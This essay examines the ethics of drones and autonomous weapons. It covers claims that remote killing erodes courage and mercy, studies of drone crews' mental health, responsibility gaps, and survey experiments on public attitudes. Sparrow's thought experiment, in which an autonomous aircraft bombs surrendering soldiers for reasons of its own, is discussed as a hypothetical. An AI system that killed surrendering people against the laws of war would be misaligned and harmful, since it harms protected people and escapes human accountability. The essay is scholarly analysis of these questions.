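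The incident is good evidence against the claim that screens block compassion. Something like a committee also made the decision to spare Anitin. But the incident proves less about the pilot in Nevada, for two reasons. The law already forbids killing a person who is clearly surrendering, so if Anitin's surrender was clear, sparing him was a duty and not mercy in Sparrow's sense. Ukrainian drone pilots are also often in danger themselves, so the case doesn't test whether someone who is perfectly safe can feel pity through a camera.

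Rebera and Wood conclude that armies mainly need new examples to teach from, such as Anitin's surrender. This conclusion is modest and probably right, although one widely reported case doesn't show how often pilots hold their fire.

### Rules for people with time to think

The ideal of the honourable soldier has changed before. In 1139 a council of the Catholic Church condemned the art of crossbowmen and archers as "hateful to God", yet soldiers later found ways to fight honourably with far deadlier weapons. Neil Renic, who objects to one-sided campaigns on grounds of reciprocity, not character, has traced this change. As Rebera and Wood summarise his history, warriors once based their right to kill mainly on their willingness to face danger. Submarines, snipers, bombers and finally drones made that justification harder to maintain. The ideal gradually shifted towards what Renic calls combat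 responsibility, which means professional, humane conduct and obedience to the rules of war.

Olsthoorn draws on Renic to argue that restraint in using violence defines the soldier better than accepting risk does, so justice and temperance matter more than physical courage. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2019), a review of a book on military virtues, similarly suggests that a Reaper drone crew would need justice, mildness and practical wisdom to decide well about using force, whether or not they needed physical courage. Practical wisdom is the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation and judge how to respond.

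Marcus Schulzke argues that drone pilots should rely more on rules than on virtues. Rules make soldiers' conduct more uniform, and a superior can more easily check whether a pilot followed a rule than whether she acted virtuously. Rules are hard to interpret in the middle of a battle, but a pilot in Nevada has time, rest and advice. She can usually wait before firing without getting hurt, though waiting may still endanger troops or civilians on the ground. It is therefore fair to hold her to more and stricter rules than an infantryman.

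Rebera and Wood call this view Rebalancing and object that a virtuous person knows what to do in easy cases as readily as a rule-follower does, while in hard cases the rule needs as much interpretation as the virtue. They add that if a rule gives a clear answer where good judgement gives none, there is reason to suspect the rule. They also accuse Schulzke of a double standard because he says that judging virtue requires examining motives, while judging compliance requires examining only conduct. But one can assess whether conduct was just or merciful without examining motives, and one can ask whether somebody followed a rule out of respect for it or out of fear.

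Their point about hard cases is less convincing than the rest. Clear rules are often most useful when judgement fails. Suppose a commander forbids any strike while a child is visible within 200 metres of the target. The rule will sometimes stop a strike that a wise pilot would have carried out, but it also stops tired or eager pilots from talking themselves into a bad one. An inspector can also check the recorded video to see whether the crew followed the rule, which is easier than checking whether they showed enough compassion. Schulzke can claim these advantages for rules while agreeing that someone needs good judgement to write them and to recognise exceptions.

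One possible defence of Rebalancing is that drone strikes divide the work among teams that act in sequence, and such teams have a special need for common rules. One team may identify the target, another look for civilians, a third weigh the expected harm and a fourth fire. Rebera and Wood reply that intelligence officers, planners, lawyers and aircrew have long divided up attacks in much the same way, and that every one of them still needs integrity and judgement. If drones divide the work further, the difference is only one of degree.

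Rebera and Wood apply the same idea to the whole dispute. If lower risk turned fighting into something else, such as mere killing, it might need a wholly different ethics. But so long as risk falls only by degrees, they expect it to disturb military ethics only by degrees. This inference is weak because a gradual change can cross a threshold. Lowering a bridge a little at a time will eventually stop lorries from passing under it, and some writers think zero risk is such a threshold. Olsthoorn, discussing a book on honour by Alexander Welsh, says that the difference between running no risk and running a limited one is "not merely gradual". Rebera and Wood set aside cases in which risk falls so far that fighting becomes illegitimate, so they have not shown that there is no such threshold.

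Rebera and Wood's account of what has changed is better than that inference. Soldiers who fight from safety have more time, less stress and fewer distractions, so they should get difficult decisions right more often, and we should forgive fewer of their mistakes. A drone crew that shoots a farmer carrying a spade after watching him for an hour does not have the excuse that a frightened rifleman might have. Rebera and Wood also think that remote crews will need certain intellectual virtues more, such as knowing when to distrust a computer's assessment and when to listen to a junior colleague who disagrees with it.

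They are equally sceptical about exaggerated claims for virtue. A soldier deciding whether to break off an attack to rescue a wounded comrade needs practical wisdom whether he relies on virtue or on rules, and so does the drone pilot in Nevada. A well-trained rule-follower will also decide quickly when the case is easy, and a virtuous man will also have to think when it is hard.

### The manned torpedo

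Late in the Second World War, the Japanese navy armed some of its submarines with the Kaiten, a torpedo steered by a man inside it. The pilot had no chance of surviving, and the navy gave up his life for a small gain in accuracy. Olsthoorn opens both of his papers on riskless killing with this weapon because it is the reverse of a drone.

The comparison is a useful test because the Kaiten puts its operator at the greatest possible risk. Suppose one submarine sinks a warship with an ordinary torpedo and another sinks an identical ship with a Kaiten. The sailors die in the same way and for the same cause. The Kaiten is worse because it kills one more person. If danger to the operator improved a weapon's moral standing, the Kaiten would be the better of the two, and putting three men inside would make it better still. Whoever ordered a man into it when an ordinary torpedo would have done nearly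 as well also seems to have wronged him.

The pilot's willingness to die may tell us something about him, but even that is uncertain, because devotion and fear of disgrace can look the same from the outside. Olsthoorn calls the Kaiten pilots volunteers in his 2022 paper, but in the other he says they did not have much choice, given the shame they would have faced if they had refused. He compares them to suicide bombers who record a video before an attack, which serves as propaganda but also makes it humiliating to back out.

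About a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the writer Susan Sontag objected in *The New Yorker* to people who called the hijackers cowards. She said the word would apply better to those who kill "from beyond the range of retaliation, high in the sky", and that whatever else one said about the hijackers, "they were not cowards". Many readers were outraged, though Olsthoorn suspects that fewer of them disagreed with her point about bombing from the sky.

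In the same passage, Sontag called courage a morally neutral virtue. If she was right, the hijackers could be brave even though their attack was terrible, and a bomber crew could be cowardly in a justified attack. Sparrow leans towards the other traditional view, that courage is a virtue only in a just cause. On that view, the hijackers were not courageous, however little they feared death. On either view, their acceptance of death does not make what they did to the people in the aircraft and the buildings any better.

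Olsthoorn reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If we call drone pilots dishonourable because their lives are not at risk, he says, we will probably have to call suicide bombers honourable, and few of us would accept that. This doesn't refute Sparrow, who never claimed that more danger is always better. For Aristotle, courage lies between cowardice and recklessness, so Sparrow can say that the drone pilot faces too little danger to be brave, while the Kaiten pilot accepts so much that he is reckless. But the example does refute the simpler idea that a weapon becomes morally better when its user has to sacrifice something.

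### What drone crews risk

The drone pilots Sparrow writes about face no physical danger. In 2013 he had little more than anecdotes about whether they suffered in other ways, but by 2015 he could cite two US Air Force studies. In one, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) used medical records to compare 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The drone pilots had 25 new mental health diagnoses or courses of counselling per 1,000 pilots a year, and the others had about 16. But the groups differed in age, length of service, deployments and earlier mental health problems. After adjusting for these factors, Otto and Webber found no significant difference between the rates.

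Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 drone operators about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Of these, 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the diagnostic criteria, compared with 10 to 18 per cent in studies of troops returning from deployment. Fewer than 1 per cent of drone operators had the diagnosis in their medical records, perhaps partly because some avoid doctors for fear that a diagnosis could stop them flying.

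Kirkpatrick is therefore right that the work carries a psychological risk, though these figures suggest the risk is smaller than it is for troops in the war zone. They also give little support to the popular theory that watching people die in close-up makes drone crews especially prone to PTSD.

Enemark uses the term "moral injury" for the guilt or shame of people who believe they have betrayed their own sense of right and wrong, whether or not they broke any rule. It differs from PTSD, which has to do with losing one's sense of safety. Nobody has a reliable rate for moral injury among drone crews, because the crews work in secrecy and the few who speak publicly after leaving may not be typical. In 2020 a medical expert group advising the British Ministry of Defence identified moral injury as a possible risk for drone operators and recommended more research.

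Enemark's explanation for why they might suffer it starts with the camera. In each crew, a pilot releases the missile and a sensor operator keeps a laser on the target until the missile hits. Before a planned killing, they may watch a man for weeks and learn when he eats and whom he visits. After the strike they keep watching, and see the body and the relatives who come to collect it. Enemark calls this "tele-intimate" violence. Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British Reaper crews, thought the crew of a low-flying Tornado jet might be more emotionally detached from their targets than a Reaper crew. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review mainly about drone swarms in disaster relief, likewise concludes that physical distance does not reliably protect operators from moral distress.

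Other evidence suggests the opposite. Sparrow cites press reports of crews who were eager to attack, and of instructors who had to remind trainees that they were killing people, not "shooting electrons". Michael Haas, a former US airman, said that some crews referred to children on their screens as "terrorists in training". Enemark interprets that joke as an effort to suppress what the camera showed them, which is plausible but hard to prove. A camera can make a target seem more human to one pilot and less human to another, and an army's training and language probably influence which effect it has.

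Some drone pilots are also in physical danger, such as the Ukrainians near the front. Rebera and Wood add that American-led crews at forward bases in Afghanistan could come under mortar fire during a mission. These pilots need physical courage, and they depend on the people beside them. Sparrow's argument does not apply to them, even though they too fight by looking at a screen. A pilot who moved out of the enemy's range would no longer need physical courage, even if she flew the same aircraft, so Sparrow is describing her situation rather than the machine.

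### When nobody is left to be brave or merciful

An autonomous weapon has no pilot whose character could suffer. This might seem to answer Sparrow's complaint completely, as a machine cannot be a coward. It would also prevent moral injury in pilots, which Riesen counts among the advantages of autonomous weapons. Enemark sees a drawback, because it would also remove a restraint that protects people on the ground. A pilot who fears having to live with a killing may hold back when the law would let her fire. For that reason he would not remove the risk of moral injury altogether, though he wants states to protect their drone crews by giving them more discretion and by honouring those who refuse to fire.

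The character of the people who launch autonomous weapons still matters. A commander who sends a munition to search an area needs the judgement to choose the area well, and the moral courage to refuse when a superior wants it launched over a village. If she works near the front, she needs physical courage too. The intellectual virtues that Rebera and Wood describe become more important, since she has to decide how far to trust software that she cannot correct after launch.

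Mercy is much harder to preserve. In Sparrow's sense it is a response to a particular person, and the commander doesn't know who that person will be. Out of compassion for soldiers in general, engineers could program a munition to break off when it detects raised hands, and a soldier in Anitin's position would then survive as he did. But the rule would cover only situations the engineers had foreseen. Robert Graves did not want to shoot a German in his bath, although the law allowed it and no rule required him to hold back. A drone pilot who feels the same reluctance can act on it, at least if her superiors let her, but nobody can do so once a munition is out of contact.

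Sparrow argues that the move to remote weapons erodes all four virtues, but they don't all depend on the same thing. Physical courage and loyalty, as he defines it, depend on the operator being in danger. Mercy depends on a person who can see the target and decide not to fire. When an enemy aircraft approaches a warship whose Phalanx gun is in automatic mode, the sailors may need great courage, but if the gun fires before anyone can stop it, none of them has a chance to show mercy to the pilot.

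## Does it matter whether a person or a machine decides to fire?

Suppose an army has to destroy a gun that is shelling a town, and two unmanned aircraft with identical missiles are within range. One is a drone. Its pilot, in Nevada, watches the gun and its crew of four through the camera and fires when she is sure of the target. The other is an autonomous munition. An officer in the same building as the pilot sets it to search the valley for guns of that type and attack any it finds. An hour later, while she is away from her desk, it finds this one and attacks. Neither woman is in any danger. Suppose too that the two aircraft are equally likely to hit the wrong target, so the people who live in the valley have no reason to prefer either. If it is still worse to send the munition, it must be because a machine, rather than a person, decides to fire.

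### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The most influential argument that it matters whether a person or a machine decides to fire concerns blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Its software is working properly, has correctly assessed the situation, and has something like a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing will frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge when a machine does it.

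Sparrow assumes that an army may fight only in ways that let us fairly hold somebody responsible for the deaths. He thinks we owe our enemies at least that much, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The rules of war would also be useless if nobody had to answer for breaking them. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He considers three candidates for that responsibility.

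The designers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also come to make choices that its designers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the designers for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown children do after leaving home.

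The commander is a more natural person to blame. An artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target because she accepted that risk when she gave the order to fire. The same would be true of people who launch autonomous weapons if the weapons were merely erratic, but armies want these weapons because they expect them to choose targets well. Sparrow argues that the more a machine chooses for itself, the less an officer's orders determine what it does, until it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

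That leaves the machine to hold responsible. We could lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow says this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that mattered to us, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if we later found it was innocent. A machine like that would be a person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a person at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this step, arguing that engineers could build robots that respond to blame. But if responding to blame involves real suffering, the army would still have to worry about harming the robot.

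Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons will probably stay in the same position as child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not control but understand too little to deserve punishment. An army could declare the commanding officer responsible for whatever the machine did, but this would achieve fairness for the victims only by treating the officer unfairly. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had already used the term "responsibility gap" for harm done by learning machines for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

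Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) describes a legal version of the problem. Criminal law usually requires intent, and a programmer or commander seldom intends the unlawful harm a machine does. A commander can also be guilty of her subordinates' crimes, but generally only if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It is hard to show that a commander should have foreseen what a learning machine would do, and she cannot punish the machine afterwards.

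Sparrow's argument does not apply to every weapon that meets the usual definitions of autonomy. He says the autonomous weapons of his day raised no greater problem of responsibility than other long-range weapons that may go astray, and the Harpy seems to be one of these. The argument may also apply to some weapons that a person fires. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides to shoot, but if the icon is wrong, it is doubtful that we can blame him. The gap in responsibility therefore seems to come from relying on a machine's judgement without being able to check it, and this can happen even when a person decides to fire.

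### Negligence, bridges and deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller agree that a partly autonomous agent can leave a responsibility gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. Assuming the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But Simpson and Müller think child soldiers leave no such gap. When the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and gave them guns, its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him were responsible for the killings that followed. The children partly understood what they were doing, but that does not reduce Kony's guilt.

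The same is true when the task is legitimate. Someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets her drive off alone is negligent, and is responsible if she crashes. Kony's army is a better comparison for autonomous weapons than the boys who killed James Bulger, because somebody always sends an autonomous weapon, whereas nobody had sent the boys to do anything.

This answers Sparrow in cases where using the weapon was careless, but not in cases where a well-designed and carefully tested weapon still kills the wrong people. For those cases, Simpson and Müller turn to engineering. A bridge has to meet a standard of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. It might have to last 100 years, in temperatures from –20 to +50 degrees Celsius, and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put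 too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses because of rain so heavy that it is expected only once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because building for such rain would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

Simpson and Müller would divide responsibility for autonomous weapons in the same way. Governments should decide how reliably a weapon must distinguish fighters from civilians, engineers should build it to that standard, and commanders should use it only in the conditions for which it was approved. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. But if the standard allows for a few mistakes, and the weapon meets it, nobody is to blame when one of those mistakes kills a civilian.

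They accept that such a death matters. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson, they say that it infringes the civilian's right to life but does not violate it, because a violation requires that someone acted wrongly. Someone may still owe compensation, as a drug company may owe it to the few users harmed by a drug it was right to sell. Whether the standard may allow any such deaths depends on their argument about how to distribute risk fairly.

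Simpson and Müller therefore accept that autonomous weapons can leave no one to blame for a death, but deny that this rules them out. This seems right, because human-operated weapons leave the same gap. The pilot in Nevada might check everything she can and still mistake a man carrying a pipe for one carrying a rocket launcher. If the mistake was reasonable, neither she nor anyone else is to blame. Sparrow could answer that investigators can at least ask the pilot what she saw, whereas the officer can explain why she launched the munition but not why it attacked this man. The lack of that explanation would be a real loss to the man's relatives. But a machine can keep detailed records, and governments have often refused to explain drone strikes in which a person made the decision.

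Other replies to Sparrow put more weight on the decision to launch. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, argues that the responsibility gap lets the people who deploy the weapon "off the hook far too easily". They know that it may do something they didn't foresee, and they choose to impose that risk. Himmelreich argues that commanders have enough control over these weapons to be responsible for the harm they do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Leveringhaus adds that the state can take responsibility when no individual can. The United States paid compensation after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan without permission and murdered civilians, though nobody had ordered the killings.

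These replies do not guarantee that a court could convict anyone. An officer might be morally responsible for taking a reckless risk and still not have committed a war crime, as Human Rights Watch fears. But a legislature could make it a crime to launch such weapons recklessly, without changing the weapons.

### The soldier who kills out of hatred

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that if the munition never made mistakes, it would be mysterious why we should care that nobody would be accountable for them. Anyone who still objected to it would need an argument that doesn't rest on accountability.

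Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who accept a duty to protect pilots that would otherwise favour autonomous weapons, offered two objections to these weapons in 2015. The first is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes get moral questions wrong. The second applies even if the machine gets them right. They argue that acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, and that machines have neither. An autonomous weapon might kill exactly the people a good soldier would, but the justification for killing them could not be its reason for doing so.

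To show why a combatant's reasons matter, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who hates the people of a neighbouring country. When that country invades his own, he eagerly joins the army and kills as many of the invaders as he can. He never breaks the rules of war, but he is glad of the chance to kill people he hates. Purves and his co-authors think there is something wrong with sending such a man to fight, and that an autonomous weapon is objectionable for a similar reason, because it does not act for the right reasons either.

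The racist's motives are disturbing, but it is less clear that he wrongs the invaders he shoots. Suppose he is about to shoot the gunner who is shelling the town, and a comrade who knows his motives could knock his rifle aside. She should not, because the town needs him to fire. If he refused, she would be justified in firing the same shot herself. His hatred shows that he is a bad man and is a reason to keep him away from prisoners, but the killing still seems permissible. The munition has no such hatred. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines.

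James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, considers the original argument unsound. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who made it, did not claim that it justified an absolute ban, because autonomous weapons might make so many fewer mistakes that using them would be right on balance. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* also counts the preservation of human life as a reason for using them.

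Skerker and colleagues try to repair the argument by basing it on the soldier's *capacity* to act for moral reasons rather than on his actual reasons. They start from the moral equality of combatants.

1. By enlisting, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war.
2. A person can give up such a right only to someone who is capable of having duties.
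3. Having duties requires an understanding of the value of human life, which machines lack because they have no lives of their own to value.
4. Soldiers therefore have not given up this right to machines.
5. An enemy officer cannot pass her own permission to kill on to a machine.

For the last step, they compare the officer to a tax accountant. A client who lets her accountant see her financial papers has not given him permission to send them to another firm. They use the same argument to distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons that kill at long range. An officer who fires a missile from a submarine chooses the target himself and can understand what it means to take a life, even if he never sees the people he kills.

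Skerker and colleagues argue that a machine would not have to understand the value of life to apply the rules of war. They distinguish three kinds of mistake. A soldier can get the facts wrong, as when he takes a camera for a gun. He can judge the facts correctly but react too late or miss. Or he can know all the facts and still misjudge what is right. A machine with no understanding of morality might still obey the rules as well as a soldier does overall, because it makes fewer mistakes of the first two kinds.

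Under their theory, the invaders whom the racist kills have given up their right not to be attacked by people like him, because he is capable of acting for moral reasons even though he does not do so. Those whom the munition kills have not given up their right not to be attacked by it. This difference is strange, since the racist, like the munition, has no concern for the lives he takes. Skerker and colleagues also say that it would wrong soldiers to send sadistic sociopaths against them, because sociopaths cannot see their enemies as morally valuable, so whether a dead soldier was wronged could depend on whether the man who shot him was a sociopath.

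A more serious difficulty is that it is unclear why the munition needs permission at all. Nobody gives up rights to a rifle, because the soldier using it does the killing. Skerker and colleagues accept that the same is true of unsophisticated autonomous weapons. They think a sophisticated one has enough agency to come between the officer and the people it kills, but they do not say how much agency that takes. Their account also depends on soldiers having given up a right by enlisting. If McMahan is right that people instead become liable by being responsible for an unjust threat, the gun crew may be liable whatever attacks them. Skerker and colleagues say they are mainly trying to explain why people are averse to these weapons, and their theory may well do that even if it is false.

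### Did someone decide earlier?

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2017) thinks that the arguments from blame and from reasons share a mistake. Both describe a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them, which he considers incoherent. In his view, if the weapon is a genuine agent, it is responsible for what it does and has rights or interests of its own. If it is not an agent, its "decision" is the delayed result of decisions that people made when they designed, programmed and launched it.

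The second possibility, which Robillard (2017) thinks more likely in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, is that the weapon resembles an institution. People have drawn up its procedures, and it does not matter morally whether software or "an office building full of workers" carries them out. On this view, everyone involved is responsible for the harm according to what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. Robillard also thinks that talk of a responsibility gap is dangerous because it gives engineers and officers an excuse not to examine what they did.

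MacIntosh (2017) also sees little new in autonomous weapons, but for nearly the opposite reason. He compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle or a lawyer into a trial. In each case, we ask an agent we do not directly control to act for us, an arrangement long familiar in law and morality. But a soldier who commits a crime can go to prison. If a robot cannot, the people who sent it have to bear more of the responsibility than they would for a soldier's crime.

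Robillard's two possibilities do not cover every case. A guard dog that bites a postman has made a choice of some kind but is not morally responsible for the bite. The example does not undermine his practical conclusion, though, because the dog's owner may be responsible whether or not we call the dog an agent.

Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who decide to use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise, they say, it might be permissible to kill an elderly engineer because he helped design an aircraft thirty years earlier. This is a good reason not to treat the engineer as the one who fires. But Robillard counts the people who deploy the weapon as well as its designers, and the officer who launched the munition an hour ago is in a very different position from a retired engineer.

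Leveringhaus distinguishes the officer's large choice, to attack a certain kind of target, from the machine's small choice of one target over another. The officer decided that any gun crew in the valley should be attacked, but she did not decide on these four men. Leveringhaus thinks this is no worse than ordinary war. A soldier who fires a mortar at an enemy position does not choose which of the men there will die, since that depends on where they are when the shell lands. The comparison is convincing about *which* soldiers die. But the mortar shell lands within a minute, before the soldier's reasons for firing are likely to change, while the munition attacks an hour after the officer's decision. By then the gun may have stopped firing because the war has ended.

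### Spring guns, mines and automatic punishment

People have long used devices that injure someone when nobody is there to decide. In 1967 Marvin Katko broke into an empty farmhouse in Iowa to look for old bottles and jars. Its owners, Edward and Bertha Briney, had fixed a shotgun to a bed and wired it to the bedroom door. It shot Katko in the leg when he opened the door. The Brineys were at home, miles away, but in 1971 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award of damages against them, on the principle that an owner may not use a device to do what he would have no right to do in person.

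The Brineys were responsible even though they didn't know who would open the door, or when. The case also shows why a person's absence can matter. If Edward Briney had been standing in the bedroom, he might have seen that Katko was a petty thief and shouted at him to get out. By setting the gun in advance, he gave up the chance to adjust his response to the person who came in.

Landmines have the same defect on a much larger scale. Sparrow says that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. But a simpler objection is that mines explode under children as readily as under soldiers, and can go on doing so for decades after a war. A mine that exploded only under enemy soldiers and disarmed itself when the fighting ended would avoid most of what people object to, even though nobody would be making a decision when it exploded.

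Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that their argument gives a reason against this improved mine that does not apply to an ordinary one, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that the improved mine might still be better overall, since it would spare civilians. But it is hard to believe that sparing civilians makes the mine worse in *any* respect, which suggests that something is wrong with the argument.

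In *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish* (1985), the philosopher Warren Quinn used imaginary automatic devices to explain what gives anyone the right to harm a criminal, given that punishment does not undo the crime. He imagined people who protect themselves with machines that detect crimes, then catch and punish the criminals. Nobody can stop the machines once they are running, and the threat of punishment deters crime. If people may protect themselves by making such a threat, Quinn argued, the punishment that follows needs no further justification. He then argued that ordinary punishment, which people decide to carry out, is morally equivalent to the automatic kind. He concluded that punishing criminals does not violate their rights, because threatening to punish them did not.

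Quinn found automatic punishment easier to justify, because nobody has to choose to hurt a person when it is too late to prevent the crime. Critics of autonomous weapons have the opposite intuition, that an attack is harder to justify if nobody chooses it at the time. If Quinn is right that the two kinds of punishment are equivalent, what matters is whether it was right to set up the process, given everything it might do. The absence of a later decision does not make a harm wrong. But his machines punish only people who have ignored a warning and committed a crime, while an autonomous weapon may attack someone who has done nothing to deserve it.

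Making harm automatic does not remove responsibility for it either. *Devil's Bargains*, an essay on nuclear deterrence by David Lewis, mentions automatic retaliation as one way to deter an enemy without intending to retaliate. A leader might use such a system because he could not bring himself to intend the destruction of a city. If the system later destroyed one, he could truthfully say he never decided to retaliate, but he would still be responsible for building it.

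### The last chance not to fire

One objection to Quinn's equivalence is that a judge can change her mind. She may learn that the convicted man is innocent, or take pity on him, but the machine's victims have no such hope. Leveringhaus makes a similar point about weapons in his Argument from Human Agency. Soldiers have often refused to fire at the enemy even when ordered to. Once an autonomous weapon is out of contact and has found a target, no human can reverse the decision to kill.

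Leveringhaus does not claim that this violates anyone's rights. The gun crew may have no right to be spared, but it can still be good if the pilot spares them. He also accepts that the loss could be outweighed if autonomous weapons saved enough lives. The loss is not unique to autonomous weapons, because the crew of a bomber at high altitude can refuse only until they release the bomb, and a sailor who supervises an automatic gun may have almost no time to stop it. Leveringhaus concludes that replacing human agency raises the standard of justification that autonomous weapons must meet.

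A pilot who is free to refuse an order to fire may also fire when ordered not to. A machine that cannot show mercy is at least incapable of revenge, unless it is like the one in Sparrow's story. But the comparison between the drone and the munition assumed that both make the same number of mistakes. On that assumption, the number already includes the pilot's crimes, and her ability to spare someone she could lawfully kill is an additional benefit.

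How much is lost depends on how the officer uses the munition. If she has watched the valley all morning and the munition searches it for ten minutes, little is likely to happen that would have changed her mind. If it searches a province for three days, the enemy may surrender, or refugees may camp beside the guns. The ICRC's 2021 position paper recommended limits on how long autonomous weapons operate and over how large an area, which would keep the officer's decision close to the attack in time and place. Leveringhaus worries about weapons that nobody can call back, such as an autonomous submarine that is still searching for targets after the war ends. He compares them to landmines, though the submarine could remain much readier for combat.

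The freedom to refuse also matters when a government plans to kill many people. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz point out that some of the worst killing in history was calm and systematic, in reply to the common claim that machines would fight more humanely because they feel no fear or anger. Such killing encouraged the killers to treat their victims as less than human and weakened their sense of moral responsibility. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to have similar effects.

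This usefully shows that cruelty doesn't come only from strong feelings. But the victims in the worst of those campaigns, unlike the gun crew, were people whom nobody had any right to kill. The killers were also human, so having people carry out each killing does not guarantee restraint. Renic and Schwarz describe a danger in any organisation that turns killing into a routine, including one whose drone pilots work through a list of names.

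### A pilot who only presses the button

Suppose the army responds to its critics by giving the munition a pilot. The software still searches the valley, but it now shows the pilot each target as a red icon and fires only if she presses a button within three seconds. She has no other information, and she always presses it. The weapon attacks the same targets as before, and the gun crew would notice no difference.

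For Skerker and colleagues, this change ought to matter a lot if the pilot counts as the one who targets the gun crew, because she is capable of having duties. She would also meet the requirement that the killer be able to act for the right reasons, since she can press the button in order to save the town. These two arguments concern the firing mechanism itself. But it is hard to believe that giving her three seconds to decide makes a wrongful killing permissible. The officer who launched the original munition was just as capable of having duties, wanted to save the same town, and had longer to think about it.

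Responsibility depends more on the people around the machine. Investigators now have a pilot they can charge, but blaming her for a wrong icon would be no fairer than blaming Sparrow's fighter pilot. To find out who was at fault, they would have to ask who tested the software, who approved it, and who decided that three seconds was enough, just as they would for the autonomous version. Renic and Schwarz's worry also remains, and may be greater, because the army now employs someone to approve killings all day without thinking about them.

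The pilot has a chance to refuse, but nobody does once the autonomous munition is out of contact. Her chance is very small, though it would improve if she had a camera and ten minutes. This is the only difference here that belongs to the firing mechanism and seems to matter in itself, and a wide search by an autonomous weapon removes far more of the chance to refuse than a short one does. There is a separate dispute over whether it is also disrespectful to let a machine choose whom to kill. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Jenkins and Purves call Sparrow's contrast between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

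## Do people object to the missing risk or to the missing human?

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite public opinion, partly because the Martens Clause, in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". They argue that using a weapon most people abhor would violate the clause. In a December 2020 Ipsos poll across 28 countries, 62 per cent of respondents opposed using autonomous weapons, 21 per cent were in favour and 17 per cent were unsure, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021).

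Such a poll doesn't show what people dislike about the weapons. They might mind that no person decides, that no soldier is in danger, or that the machine could hit the wrong people. The political scientist Michael Horowitz adds in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that some may oppose all weapons. Survey experiments can separate these reasons. Researchers give randomly assigned groups versions of a story that differ in one detail. If the groups answer differently, that detail is probably the cause.

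### Soldiers in danger or out of it

In *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) tested how 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany reacted to operator risk. Everyone read a mock news article about bases in Yemen belonging to al-Qaeda, whose members had recently tried to bomb an airliner from the reader's own country. In one version, the government planned to send paratroopers. In another, it planned to fire missiles from drones. A third version described the same drone plan but added that none of the country's military personnel would be at risk. Readers then rated the plan from 1 (the country should definitely not carry it out) to 7 (it definitely should).

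Average support was 3.77 for the paratroopers, 4.00 for the drones, and 4.06 for the drones with the added sentence about risk. If people objected to killing in safety, the drones should have scored lower than the paratroopers, and lower still with the added sentence, but neither happened. The preference for drones was slight, about a tenth of a standard deviation. It was clearest in Poland, and there was no significant difference in the German sample. Telling readers that drone strikes had often killed civilians had a much larger effect, lowering support by more than a point.

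The comparison with paratroopers is imperfect because paratroopers, unlike missiles, can take prisoners. Comparing the two drone versions isolates risk better, but most readers presumably already knew that nobody sits inside a drone, so the extra sentence told them little. The question was also about what the government should do, not whether the killing was wrong. A reader might think it ignoble to kill from safety but still prefer it to risking her own country's soldiers. People subject to drone strikes may judge differently, like those in Pakistan who told journalists that drones were cowardly.

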